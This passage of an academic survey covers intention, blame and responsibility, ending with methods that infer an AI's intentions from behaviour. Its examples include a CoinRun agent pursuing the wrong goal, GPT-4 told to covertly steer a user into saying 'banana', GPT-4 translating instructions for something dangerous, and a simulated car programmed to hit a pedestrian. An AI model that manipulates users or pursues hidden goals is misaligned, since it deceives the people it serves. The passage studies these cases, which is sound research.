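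The answers of 133 people fitted this prediction. Mr B scored higher than Mr A when the request needed both votes (5.67 against 5.22 on a scale from 1 to 7), but lower when it needed only one (4.83 against 5.39). In both versions, participants thought that Mr B's vote revealed more about what he wanted, so Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation can't explain the reversal. A general tendency to see unusual or improper behaviour as more intentional can't explain it either. The differences are small, though, and Quillien and German excluded almost a third of the people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

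The formal definitions have trouble with this kind of case for a different reason. If one vote is enough and Mr B is certain that Mr A will vote yes, Mr B's own vote can't make a difference, so under the definitions he doesn't intend to get the professor her computers. Yet his average intention rating is 4.83, which is above the middle of the scale. People seem to attribute less intention when an outcome is overdetermined, whereas under the definitions there can be none.

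The account also suggests how people deal with deviant causal chains. In one study, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Bob. When asked whether she killed him intentionally, participants gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 6.78 when she recognised him and accelerated. They also rated her desire to kill him as less of a cause of his death in the accidental case (3.48 compared with 6.17). Without that desire she would not have been on the road, but the desire could easily have failed to lead to his death.

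In another study, a computer turned on the air conditioning when it detected from employees' brain implants that they wanted a cooler room. Participants gave an average rating of 4.64 for whether the employees' desires caused the room to cool, but only 3.15 for whether the employees cooled it intentionally. When the employees had to make a mental request, the two averages were almost the same, at 5.22 and 5.26. This supports the requirement that the attitude work through a decision. It doesn't solve Davidson's problem, because a climber's nerve could still fail after he had decided to let go.

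### Luck and means

People are also reluctant to call lucky successes intentional. In an experiment by Knobe, 79 per cent of participants said that an expert marksman hit a bull's-eye intentionally, but only 28 per cent said the same of a poor marksman who hit it after his hand slipped. Quillien repeated this with 198 people in *Luck and intentional action* and included versions in which the man shoots his aunt for her money. Skill mattered much less in those versions, as it had in Knobe's study.

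Quillien also compared three explanations by asking whether the man's desire caused the result, whether he knew how to achieve it, and whether pulling the trigger made it more likely. All three helped predict how intentional people thought the shot was. Causation was the best predictor (standardised coefficient 0.46), followed by know-how (0.33) and raising the probability (0.14).

It is less clear why the aunt's death seems intentional even when the shot was lucky. The desire to kill her is abnormal, which should make it seem more like a cause of her death, but the luck should make it seem less like one. Quillien and German acknowledge that current models of causal judgement can't predict which should matter more.

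In another case, people's judgments conflict with Ashton's requirement that an agent who intends an end also intend the necessary means. Joan wants to kill Bill, so she pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight, the only one containing poison, opens, and the poison kills him. People tend to say that she killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. By the counterfactual test, she intended both, because she would have had no reason to pull the lever if box eight were going to open anyway.

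Quillien's explanation is that Bill would have lived if Joan had not wanted to kill him, but box eight might have opened even if she had wanted to open a different one. He tested this and found only partial support. In any case, the puzzle is about doing something intentionally, and people might still agree that Joan pulled the lever in order to open box eight. A definition of the intention with which she acted can therefore keep Ashton's requirement, as long as nobody uses the definition to predict what people will call intentional.

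### Comparing people with language models

Researchers have asked language models similar questions. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write moral dilemmas from causal diagrams. They varied whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. They then gave ten mild scenarios to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

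People rated harm as more intentional and less permissible when it was a means to an end and when the agent could have avoided it. Both language models showed broadly the same pattern. Whether the harm was avoidable affected people's intention ratings more than whether it was a means (estimated effects of 0.33 and 0.19). Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear effect on intention ratings.

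Some of the scenarios did not clearly distinguish means from side effects. In one, an architect renovates a park, and the text describes both depriving residents of the park and disappointing them as a means to better facilities. But the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities, so by the counterfactual test it is a side effect. GPT-4 had trouble telling means from side effects when it wrote the scenarios, so the researchers had to supervise that stage.

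Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the Knobe effect in language models. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional the side effects were in 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones. The human figure comes from an earlier study of 22 people who answered 20 of the scenarios.

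| Who answered | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |
| People | 3.15 | |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning introduces the effect. But the original models may just have been bad at the task, since a model that doesn't follow the question will give similar ratings to both kinds of scenario. The fine-tuned models also don't closely match people. The three smaller ones in the table rated helpful side effects 6.1 to 6.6 on average, while people rated them 4.5.

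The researchers almost eliminated the effect by replacing a fine-tuned model's internal activity at a single layer with that of the original model. They conclude that a few layers contain the bias. But each layer's activity carries forward the results of all earlier layers, so the replacement also undoes most of what fine-tuning changed up to that point. All these models are small compared with leading systems, so the results may not apply to those.

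### The ordinary concept and the formal definitions

Calling the asymmetry a bias assumes that the harm and the benefit are equally intentional. If Quillien and German are right, people are applying their ordinary concept correctly, and a model that gave both the same rating would be misusing the word "intentional". Experiments can help decide between these views, but they can't show that courts or engineers should use the ordinary concept. Knobe himself says that ordinary language doesn't settle the question, and that side effects might truly be unintentional whatever people call them. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) similarly treats human answers to trolley problems as descriptions of how people respond, not as prescriptions for how AI systems should act.

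Courts have some reason to care about the ordinary concept of intention, because juries often apply it. If jurors think like Knobe's participants, they may find intention more readily when they disapprove of the result, even if the evidence about the defendant's state of mind is the same. That would be a reason to give clearer directions like the one in *Woollin*, under which jurors consider what the defendant foresaw.

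The ordinary concept of intention could obscure what the designer of an AI system needs to know. Suppose a recommender chooses posts only for clicks and, as a side effect, makes some users more hostile and others more tolerant. If people judged it as they judge the chairman, they would say it intentionally made some users more hostile, but not that it intentionally made others more tolerant. To predict what the recommender will do next, the designer has to find out whether it would choose the same posts if the users' opinions were going to change anyway, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the change is good or bad.

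## What intention adds to blame and moral responsibility

Participants in Knobe's experiment strongly blamed the chairman for harm he wasn't trying to cause, so a measure of blame can't depend entirely on intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into three parts: whether the action caused the outcome, whether the agent intended it, and how blameworthy the agent is for it. They define each part separately, and their definition of blameworthiness doesn't mention intention.

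### Degree of blameworthiness

Suppose an agent did a, could have done b instead, and φ is a bad outcome. The first step is to find how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ = Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if b), or 0 if this is negative

The second step allows for sacrifice. We don't usually blame a man for failing to save his friend if he could have done so only by giving up his own life. The formula therefore reduces δ when the alternative is more costly:

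blameworthiness relative to b = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N

The extra cost is 0 if b costs no more than a. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure calculated for any of them.

Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 1 − 1 = 0 for each of the others. If pulling the lever costs 6 more than doing nothing and N is 10, blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 4/10 = 0.32. If N is 100, it falls only to 0.752.

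Because the formula considers one outcome at a time, it doesn't give an overall verdict on an action. In the basic trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a bystander who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, although most people approve of pulling it. If he did nothing, he would be fully blameworthy for the deaths of the five people on the main track, minus any reduction for the cost of pulling. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) addresses such conflicts by distinguishing simple responsibility from responsibility without an excuse.

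The formula can also assign more blameworthiness for a side effect than for the agent's goal. Bob's fire raises the chance that Alice's car burns from 0 to 1, and the chance that the insurer pays a fraudulent claim from 0 to 0.8. Leaving the garage standing costs him nothing, so his blameworthiness is 1 for the unintended destruction of the car and 0.8 for the fraud he intended.

This depends on what counts as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the burdens of an action, such as effort, danger or distress, so losing the chance of a payout isn't a cost of leaving the garage alone. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) builds the formula into models learned from data and defines an action's cost as the negative of its expected utility. If we rescale Bob's utilities so that his worst result is 0 and his best is 1, setting the fire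 has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving the garage alone has 0.3. With N at 1, his blameworthiness for the car falls to 0.5, and it would fall further if he expected a larger payout.

### Whose probabilities count

A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may have believed that he was driving safely. If we judge him by the probabilities he assigned, he is almost blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow us to use the probabilities he should have assigned, as they do for a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug. They leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

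Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, instead calls an agent blameworthy for an outcome only if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. This excuses people who had a way to prevent harm but couldn't have known about it. It also seems to excuse the lazy doctor, unless we blame him for the earlier decision not to read the warnings.

### Why praise needs intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of praiseworthiness for good outcomes, which is 0 if the agent did not intend the outcome. They reason that we don't typically praise people for unintended results, although we may well blame them. Knobe's participants likewise gave little praise to the chairman who helped the environment without caring about it. A plausible explanation is that people can deserve blame for taking too little care to avoid a harm, whereas someone indifferent to a benefit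 has made no effort to achieve it.

Praise also differs from blame in what it compares. Almost anyone could have shot a friend today, so if we compared an action with every alternative, we would have to praise people for their friends' survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action only with a default, usually doing nothing. They also want cost to increase praise, so that someone who risks his life deserves more. Their formula for an action costlier than the default is, in its simplest form:

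praiseworthiness = δ + (1 − δ) × (M + extra cost) / M

Here δ is the increase in the chance of the good outcome, and M plays the role of N. The formula seems to contain a mistake. Pulling the lever raises the sixth person's chance of survival by 0.8, so with an extra cost of 6 and M at 10, praiseworthiness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.12. But the formula is meant to keep the figure from exceeding 1. Removing the first M from the fraction gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is presumably closer to what was intended. The same cost then reduces blame for not pulling the lever and raises praise for pulling it.

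The final definition uses the lowest cost of any action that would have been at least as effective. This prevents people from earning extra praise for effort made for another purpose.

Since praise requires intention, the 2018 definition's problem with ties also affects praise. A passer-by might be able to save a drowning man equally well with either of two ropes. If the reference set included throwing the second rope, the passer-by would deserve no praise for throwing the first.

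### Looking forward and looking back

Under the formula, blameworthiness is judged from the moment before the action, so two drunk drivers who take the same risk are equally blameworthy for an accident, even if only one of them hits anybody. Whether an agent intended to bring about an outcome is judged from the same moment, which is why a failed assassin can still have intended a death. Causation depends on what actually happened, and so does whether an action was intended, because the agent must have performed it.

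Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2008 study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman to show that people treat these questions differently. People judge how wrong an action is largely by what the agent believed and wanted, but when they judge whether the agent should be punished, they also consider what the action caused. Intention affects both judgements. People who judge this way would consider the two drivers about equally wrong, but would give a harsher punishment to the one who hit somebody. An AI system deciding what to do faces only the forward-looking questions, since nothing has happened yet.

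### Jones and Black

The formula is most controversial when there is a backup. In Frankfurt's story, Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if he doesn't. If Jones doesn't know about Black, he is fully blameworthy by his own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a Jones who is unsure what Black wants and how persuasive he is. If Jones thinks Black would succeed with probability p, he believes Smith is certain to die if poisoned and will die with probability p otherwise. His blameworthiness for the death, ignoring costs, is therefore 1 − p. If he thinks Black has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, it is 0.1. If he is certain Black would succeed, it is 0, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he intends to kill Smith.

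They find this reasonable and compare Jones to the man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army is certain to succeed, the voter does not seem blameworthy for the result. In practice nobody could be certain of that, so his blameworthiness would be low but not zero.

The comparison is not very convincing, because there is nothing wrong with voting. Black never has to act, and an eager Jones poisons Smith just as he would have if Black had stayed at home. It is hard to see why knowing about Black should excuse him. If it did, a murderer could reduce his blame by asking a reliable accomplice to stand by. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that we should compare the murderer's whole plan with having no plan, which gives a blameworthiness of 1, but that reply doesn't work if the accomplice turns up uninvited.

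A better defence is that Jones is fully blameworthy for a more specific outcome. His action raises the chance that Smith dies of poison from 0 to 1, without changing the chance that Smith dies. This seems right, but it changes the question from how likely the death was to how likely Jones was to cause it.

A further difficulty is that Jones's dislike of shooting strengthens the case that he intended the death while reducing his blame for it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the dislike made him count as intentionally causing the death in both settings, rather than only where Black would fail. But if we treat it as a cost of not poisoning, it also lowers his blameworthiness. Suppose p is 0.5, having to shoot would cost him 5, and N is 10. The expected extra cost is then 2.5, and his blameworthiness falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

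### Blame in groups

A group can do great harm even if none of its members makes much difference. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. A fisherman's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine others overfish. If he thinks each of the others has an independent 50 per cent chance of overfishing, his blameworthiness is far below one in a billion. More accurate beliefs wouldn't raise it, because he correctly predicted that at least 10 others would overfish.

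An older measure, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, avoids this result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility of an agent who is a cause of an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent alone. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each majority voter has responsibility 1. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man's choice mattered, so each has responsibility 1/91.

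These figures aren't shares of a total. They add up to almost 2 for the 11 voters, and to 6 for the majority in a 6–5 vote. The rule is somewhat arbitrary. Halpern mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, and cites evidence that people also consider how many different changes would make someone's contribution decisive.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected to have. Each of the ten marksmen in the firing squad has a one-in-ten chance of holding the live rifle, so each has blame 1/10, although only one of them killed the prisoner. Smith's death depends on the poison if we hold fixed the fact that Black did not intervene. This requires no change to what actually happened, so Jones's responsibility is 1, compared with a blameworthiness of 0 if Black was certain to succeed.

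Friedenberg and Halpern instead extend the blameworthiness formula to groups. They measure how far the group could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating, then lower the blame according to how burdensome coordinating would have been. For example, fishermen who overfish have little blame as a group if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

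To divide the group's blame among its members, they use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. We imagine the members joining the group one at a time, record how much each adds to its blame, and average over every possible order. This is the only method that meets three conditions:

- the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group;
- changing the members' names does not change their shares;
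- a member who adds at least as much to every subgroup's blame in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share.

We assume that coordinating would have had no downside for the two shooters. The first never misses, and he thinks the second has a 10 per cent chance of missing. If only the first had held fire, the chance of death would have fallen by 0.1. If only the second had, it would not have fallen at all, and if both had, it would have fallen by 1. The first shooter therefore adds 0.1 to the reduction if he is counted first, and 1 if he is counted second. His share of the blame is the average, 0.55, and the second shooter's is 0.45. This seems a better answer than the 0.1 he gets from the original formula.

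The method's result for Jones is less satisfactory. If Black was certain to succeed, neither man could have saved Smith alone, so each gets half the blame. Jones is no longer blameless, but he gets no more blame than Black, who only stood by.

Friedenberg and Halpern also work through an example in which a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Each figure below is based on the beliefs and costs of the member it describes. The first member thinks each colleague has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points.

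| Member | Group's blame | Her own blame |
|---|---|---|
| Votes no, and would find it costly to switch | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| The same, but could switch at a quarter of the cost | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| The same as the first, but thinks pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The same as the first, but thinks colleagues have a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| The same as the first, but votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

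The third member has slightly more blame than the first, although the group has less, because her own vote matters more when pressure is less effective. The last member still has some blame despite voting yes, since she could have helped persuade the others.

Dividing blame in this way faces several objections. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and doesn't divide into a share for each. He would presumably reject the first condition. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value may assign more blame to people who contribute more to a shared task.

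The method also ignores who formed the intention. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) predicts that people will hold the party that decides on a plan more responsible than the party that carries it out, because deciding sets the intention. In its example, BP made the decisions, Halliburton implemented them, and BP received the heavier legal punishment. Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) have since written about intent in *Intents in Actions*.

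### Rival accounts of responsibility

Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, since a person can be responsible for a good outcome or a justified harm without being to blame for it. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. None of these conditions refers to intention. The third is circular as stated because it uses the concept of responsibility, and accounts of responsibility differ mainly in how they spell it out.

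Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent minimised the probability of causing the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula measures how far the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome itself. Beckers combines the two, holding that an agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, if possible, the probability of causing it.

A stricter tradition takes "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a man who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. If driving on would have been safe, he could have prevented the crash, so he counts as responsible along with the lorry driver, though hardly anyone would blame him. The same test can leave nobody responsible. In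 *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), either of two factories can kill the fish in a river by polluting it. Neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might pollute, so even a factory that pollutes alone isn't responsible.

The table applies these accounts to the shooters and to a case adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In that case, a captor will shoot twenty prisoners unless a hostage shoots one of them, chosen by lot, and the hostage does so. The answers are calculated from the definitions as Beckers describes them, counting only direct causes for Braham and van Hees.

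| Who shoots | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Braham and van Hees | Beckers | Guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shooter whose partner has a 10 per cent chance of missing | 0.1 | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| A shooter whose partner never misses | 0 | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| The hostage | 0 | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

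If the partner never misses, the shooter can't make the death less likely by holding fire, but he can avoid causing it. Braham and van Hees, like Beckers, treat that as enough to make him responsible. For the prisoner who dies, the hostage's choice lowers the chance of being killed from 1 to 0.05 but raises the chance of being killed by the hostage from 0 to 0.05. Braham and van Hees count only the second change, which seems harsh. Beckers gives the more plausible answer in all three cases.

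These accounts can omit intention partly because they already include something similar. Ashton remarks that his 2021 definition of direct intent overlaps strongly with the standard account of moral responsibility. The definition's test for whether an agent aimed at a result is whether some other action was less likely to cause it, which is almost the same as testing whether δ is above 0.

Even so, agents with different intentions can get the same blameworthiness score. A marksman in the firing squad can reduce the prisoner's chance of death by only 0.1, and the shooter whose partner might miss can reduce his victim's chance by the same amount. Suppose the marksman is a conscript who would be delighted if the prisoner escaped, while the shooter wants his victim dead. If they would lose equally by refusing, the formula makes them equally blameworthy. Intention distinguishes them, but Halpern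 and Kleiman-Weiner give no rule for combining it with blameworthiness. The 2015 model of trolley judgements does combine intention with consequences, giving intention four times as much weight, but it predicts whether people will find an action permissible, not how much they will blame the agent.

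## Inferring an artificial agent's intentions from its behaviour

We can't distinguish the reluctant conscript from the shooter without knowing what each wants. In the examples so far we stipulated this, but we can't do that for a neural network, because its designers know what they rewarded but not necessarily what it learned to pursue. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition of intention, which relies on behaviour alone.

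### Fixing an outcome and watching the policy

The behavioural definition treats an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every version of its environment. We first observe which policy the agent follows in the original environment. We then fix certain outcomes, in certain settings, at the values they would take under that policy, and observe which policy the agent follows now. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if its policy changes and fixing fewer of them, or fixing them in fewer settings, would not have changed it.

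The subjective definition compares expected utilities in the agent's own model. To infer intentions from behaviour, we instead intervene in the real environment, which doesn't require knowing any utilities. To test Bob, we could pay him the insurance money without a fire and see whether he still burns the garage, then repeat the experiment with Alice's car already wrecked and no payment. Bob has to know about the payment, since a secret one wouldn't stop him. The experiment therefore changes what the agent believes as well as what happens, which is a problem when testing language models.

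The definition covers any system that adapts. For example, a thermostat behaviourally intends a room to be warm if it stops heating the room when the sun warms it. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, but think that the more closely a system resembles an agent that maximises utility, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it.

They also state a theorem, that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if:

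1. under every intervention, the agent follows a policy with the highest possible expected utility;
2. the agent follows its current policy instead of an alternative only if the current policy is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the current policy would give them does not change the expected utility of an agent that keeps following that policy.

Suppose the agent switches to an alternative once we fix the outcomes. By the first assumption, the alternative must now be at least as good as the current policy, which is condition 2 of the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose condition 2 holds. If the alternative is now better, the agent switches because the agent is optimal. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could choose either, but by the second assumption it switches.

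The second assumption deals with the case where Bob is indifferent and might burn the garage out of habit, but it is a strong assumption. The recommender violates it before we fix anything, because it shows addictive content even though matching the user's taste would work equally well.

The proof also doesn't show that the sets are minimal, which matters when the agent has several alternatives. Daniel, the philanthropist, intends both the schools and the clinics under the subjective definition. The behavioural test finds only the schools, because guaranteeing them is enough to make him switch programs and guaranteeing the clinics is not. If the reference set includes every available policy, the two assumptions guarantee that the agent subjectively intends whatever the test finds, but the test may still miss other outcomes the agent intends.

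### The coin and the end of the level

Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Di Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored coins elsewhere. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so by the behavioural test it did not intend to get the coin.

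Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. On an ordinary level the two agents would look much the same, because the way to the coin is also the way to the end.

A complete test would fix every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible. Fixing the coin alone shows only that the first agent had some other reason to keep running. It might have wanted both the coin and the end of the level, although this is unlikely because it tended to ignore coins elsewhere. Moving the coin closer also doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to pick it up. A stricter test would give the agent the coin outright.

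### GPT-4 and the ambulance

Ward and colleagues fixed outcomes for GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by changing the prompt. They counted its policy as changed if the meaning of its answer changed.

In one case, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it advises him to take the aspirin unless he is allergic. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

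In another case, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. If he suggested an apple, it kept steering him towards a banana, so it did not intend to make him say "apple". The researchers also told GPT-4 in one variation that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then tried to get him to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once he had.

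Ward and colleagues report only single exchanges, so these examples are early illustrations rather than measurements. They also note that a model's answers can depend on subtle features of the prompt. A proper experiment would repeat each exchange many times and include control prompts that add something irrelevant. The apple is one such control, and it shows that GPT-4 was not reacting to just any fruit. The banana game is a useful check because the researchers already knew the goal. The ambulance case is closer to the test's intended use because the prompt contained no stated goal.

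In a third case, a user asks GPT-4 to translate instructions for making something dangerous, and it does. If he also names the thing and says he already knows how to make it, GPT-4 refuses. Its behaviour changes when the user's knowledge is guaranteed, so the test strangely implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him.

Ward and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user named it, just as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Or it may have known the purpose all along, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to teach the user something dangerous. The test can't distinguish a change in beliefs, as in the first explanation, from a change in goals, as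 in the second.

A control prompt would help a little. The user could name the dangerous thing but say he does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the cause would be the name and not the guarantee, and the test would no longer be evidence that GPT-4 intended to teach. We still wouldn't know whether the name had changed GPT-4's beliefs or its goals.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an agent with fixed utilities that responds optimally to the intervention itself. In a conversation, the only way to guarantee an outcome is to tell the model about it. The model may not accept the statement, or may infer something else from it, such as that it is being tested. Its answer might then depend on that inference instead of on the outcome.

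### The heater

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises utility. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) objects to starting from this assumption. Following Anscombe, he wants to find out why people act as they do before judging whether they are rational. Compagno and Zennaro (2026) develop this idea into a formal method in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*.

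A structural final model, so named because it concerns ends, consists of two copies of the same causal model with the same background facts. The first copy describes what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. The second describes what happens when it does, and is the only one observers see. The agent chooses its action based on the value that a variable the action affects would have had in the first copy.

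The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure and acts quickly enough that the background facts don't change in the meantime.

One use of the model is to detect whether an agent is present. Suppose the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, but neither affects the other. Without an agent, the heater should be on equally often in good and bad weather. If it is on more often in bad weather, either the causal model is missing an arrow or somebody is operating the heater. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 observations with such an agent and used a statistical test to find the expected relation between heater and weather.

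In the simulation, good weather and the heater each add 1 to the temperature. If the agent does nothing, the weather has a 50 per cent chance of being good and the heater has a 50 per cent chance of being on. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not. The table shows the four equally likely cases and omits a tiny amount of random noise.

| Weather | Heater if left alone | Temperature if left alone | Agent sets heater | Actual temperature |
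|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Bad | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Good | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Good | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

The heater is now on only in bad weather, which reveals the agent. But in the second row the agent switches off a heater that would have kept the room warm, so the room is cold a quarter of the time, as often as it would be without the agent. The obvious fix is to have the agent leave the heater alone when the room would be warm enough anyway. The heater would then be on all the time in bad weather and half the time in good weather, so the method would still work.

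This kind of evidence is only as reliable as the causal model. A switch wired to a weather sensor would produce the same data as an agent. An agent can also go undetected, as Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge. If it sets the heater at random, the heater and the weather stay unrelated, although the heater may be on more or less often than before. If it does what the system would have done by itself, the data don't reveal it at all. They compare this with an old philosophical puzzle about how letting your arm fall differs from lowering it at the same speed.

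### The smoker

The model's other use is to find out what an agent is aiming at. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. Compagno points out that somebody who smokes for pleasure would give up if cigarettes stopped being pleasant, but not if they stopped being harmful. An experimenter can therefore remove each effect in turn and see whether the agent stops.

In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, the agent smokes about 60 per cent of the time, as calculated from their equations. Setting the lung damage to 0 doesn't change this, but if the pleasure is set to 0, the agent never smokes. Compagno and Zennaro conclude that it smokes for pleasure.

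Like Duff's test, this removes an outcome instead of guaranteeing it. The difference matters here because the simulated agent smokes if its pleasure would have been above 1 had it not intervened. If we fixed the pleasure at 2, the agent would smoke every time, although smoking could no longer affect its pleasure. The counterfactual test implies that somebody who smoked for pleasure would then have no reason to smoke. The heater's operator behaves more sensibly, at least in bad weather with the heater off, because it acts when it would otherwise lack what it wants.

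The experiment therefore shows which effect the agent responds to, but not whether the agent is trying to bring that effect about. We can learn more by fixing the effect at several values. An agent that stops acting both when pleasure is impossible and when pleasure is certain was probably acting to get it.

The method has the advantage of assuming nothing about what is rational, so it could reveal that somebody smokes in order to damage their lungs. But because it assumes that agents know the true causal structure, it can't yet represent Bob's mistake about his insurance. It also handles only one action and one goal at a time, and Compagno and Zennaro leave more general versions to later work.

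### Scoring nearby scenarios

After an accident, investigators may have the agent's software and a record of events, but no experiments in which somebody guaranteed the outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes a method for such cases. It uses three probabilities of reaching the outcome: the highest that any policy could achieve (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the probability under the agent's own policy (P). It then defines:

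agency = P_max − P_min
intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome, and so how strong its behaviour is as evidence of intention. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent did everything it could to reach the outcome and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid it. Over a sequence of events, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more agency.

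The thesis applies this to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road after a parked truck blocks its view. The author programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. During the accident, the car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, because a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian too. This was below the method's minimum agency of 0.5, so the method generated similar scenarios by varying the puddle on the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was in the way. The table compares the car with two others, counting the original accident as one of the scenarios.

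| How the car drives | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

A quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The thesis calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The results match how the author designed the three cars, but nobody has yet compared the scores with human judgements.

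The larger problem is that the score measures how far an agent's behaviour promotes an outcome, not whether the outcome is its reason for acting. Bob's intention quotient and agency are both 1 for the destruction of Alice's car. His quotient is also 1 for the insurance payment, but his agency is only 0.8 because the insurer might refuse to pay. The method would therefore give slightly better evidence that he intended to destroy the car than that he intended to get the money.

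Other scenarios could correct this, such as one in which Alice parks down the street and Bob burns his garage but leaves her car alone. But the thesis's automatic methods would exclude this scenario, because they keep only those that stay close to the original events and still end in the same outcome.

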